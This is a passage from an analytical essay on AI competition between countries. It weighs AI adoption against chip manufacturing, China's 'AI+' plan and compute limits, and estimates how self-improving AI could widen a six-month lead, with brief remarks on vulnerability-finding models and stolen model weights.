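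A large country can gain more from using AI widely than from making AI hardware. For example, if the AI hardware industry is 3% of a country's economy and doubles in size, the economy grows by 3%. If another country buys its hardware abroad, uses AI in 60% of its economy and produces 10% more there, its economy grows by 6%.

Leading an industry can matter more to a small country. At its third-quarter rate, SK Hynix would make about 333 trillion won in operating profit over a full year, equal to about an eighth of South Korea's 2024 economic output of around 2,550 trillion won. Leading the memory industry therefore matters a great deal to South Korea as long as memory prices stay high. Three historical cases are also a small sample, and in none of them could one country stop another from using the technology as easily as the United States can withhold chips.

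China's policy is closer to Ding's advice than America's is. Its "AI+" plan aims for AI agents, applications and devices to reach 70% of the economy by 2027 and 90% by 2030, although Rhodium Group considers these targets vague and hard to measure. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* concludes that the United States would have a decisive advantage if compute and the race to human-level AI were all that mattered, and that China is pursuing a different approach.

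But spreading AI takes compute. Unlike a steam engine, which served the factory that bought it, an AI agent uses an accelerator in a data center whenever it works. For this reason, Rhodium Group expects the chip shortage to hold back China's plan. Infrastructure therefore still matters under Ding's thesis, which suggests that a country needs reliable access to hardware more than it needs to make its own, and that a government with a trustworthy supplier may gain more by helping hospitals and small companies adopt AI than by paying for a fab.

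### Short leads and AI that improves itself

The best reply to Ding is that AI may differ from electricity because it can help develop better AI. Rhodium Group notes that leading companies already use their models to speed up work on the next ones. If that effect becomes strong, a lead of a few months could grow instead of fading.

The previous section's estimates imply that effective compute for training grows about 50-fold a year, fivefold from more hardware and tenfold from better software. A company six months ahead therefore has about 7 times its rival's effective compute. If its AI becomes good enough to make software progress three times as fast, while hardware grows as before, software improves 1,000-fold a year and effective compute grows 5,000-fold. When the rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader has about 71 times its effective compute, and that ratio holds if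 both then progress at the same speed.

At today's pace, it would take about 13 months to cover a 71-fold gap, so the six-month lead has roughly doubled. That is serious but could still be overcome. If AI made software progress ten times as fast, the same six months would open a gap equal to more than three years of progress at today's pace. The argument depends on the size of the speedup, and nobody has measured one near tenfold.

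Chips may limit the speedup. Developers use most of their compute for experiments, and AI researchers with better ideas would still have to test them. If only half of software progress became three times as fast, because the other half had to wait for accelerators, the gap would be 22-fold, or between 9 and 10 months of today's progress. The country with more compute could run more tests, so self-improving AI would make infrastructure as well as models more valuable. The aging of accelerators would also matter less, since a stock that others will overtake in two years could still determine what happens before then.

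A short lead can matter even without self-improvement. A model that finds unknown flaws in software lets its owner temporarily see a rival's weaknesses while the rival cannot. Rhodium Group quotes Zhou Hongyi, who heads the Chinese security company 360, calling this "one-way transparency". A follower that gets an equally good model eight months later can repair its systems, but it can't undo what happened in the meantime.

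Keeping the most capable models private would stop rivals from distilling them but would not prevent theft. Anyone who stole the trained parameters would have the leader's best model at once, but would still need enough accelerators to run it.
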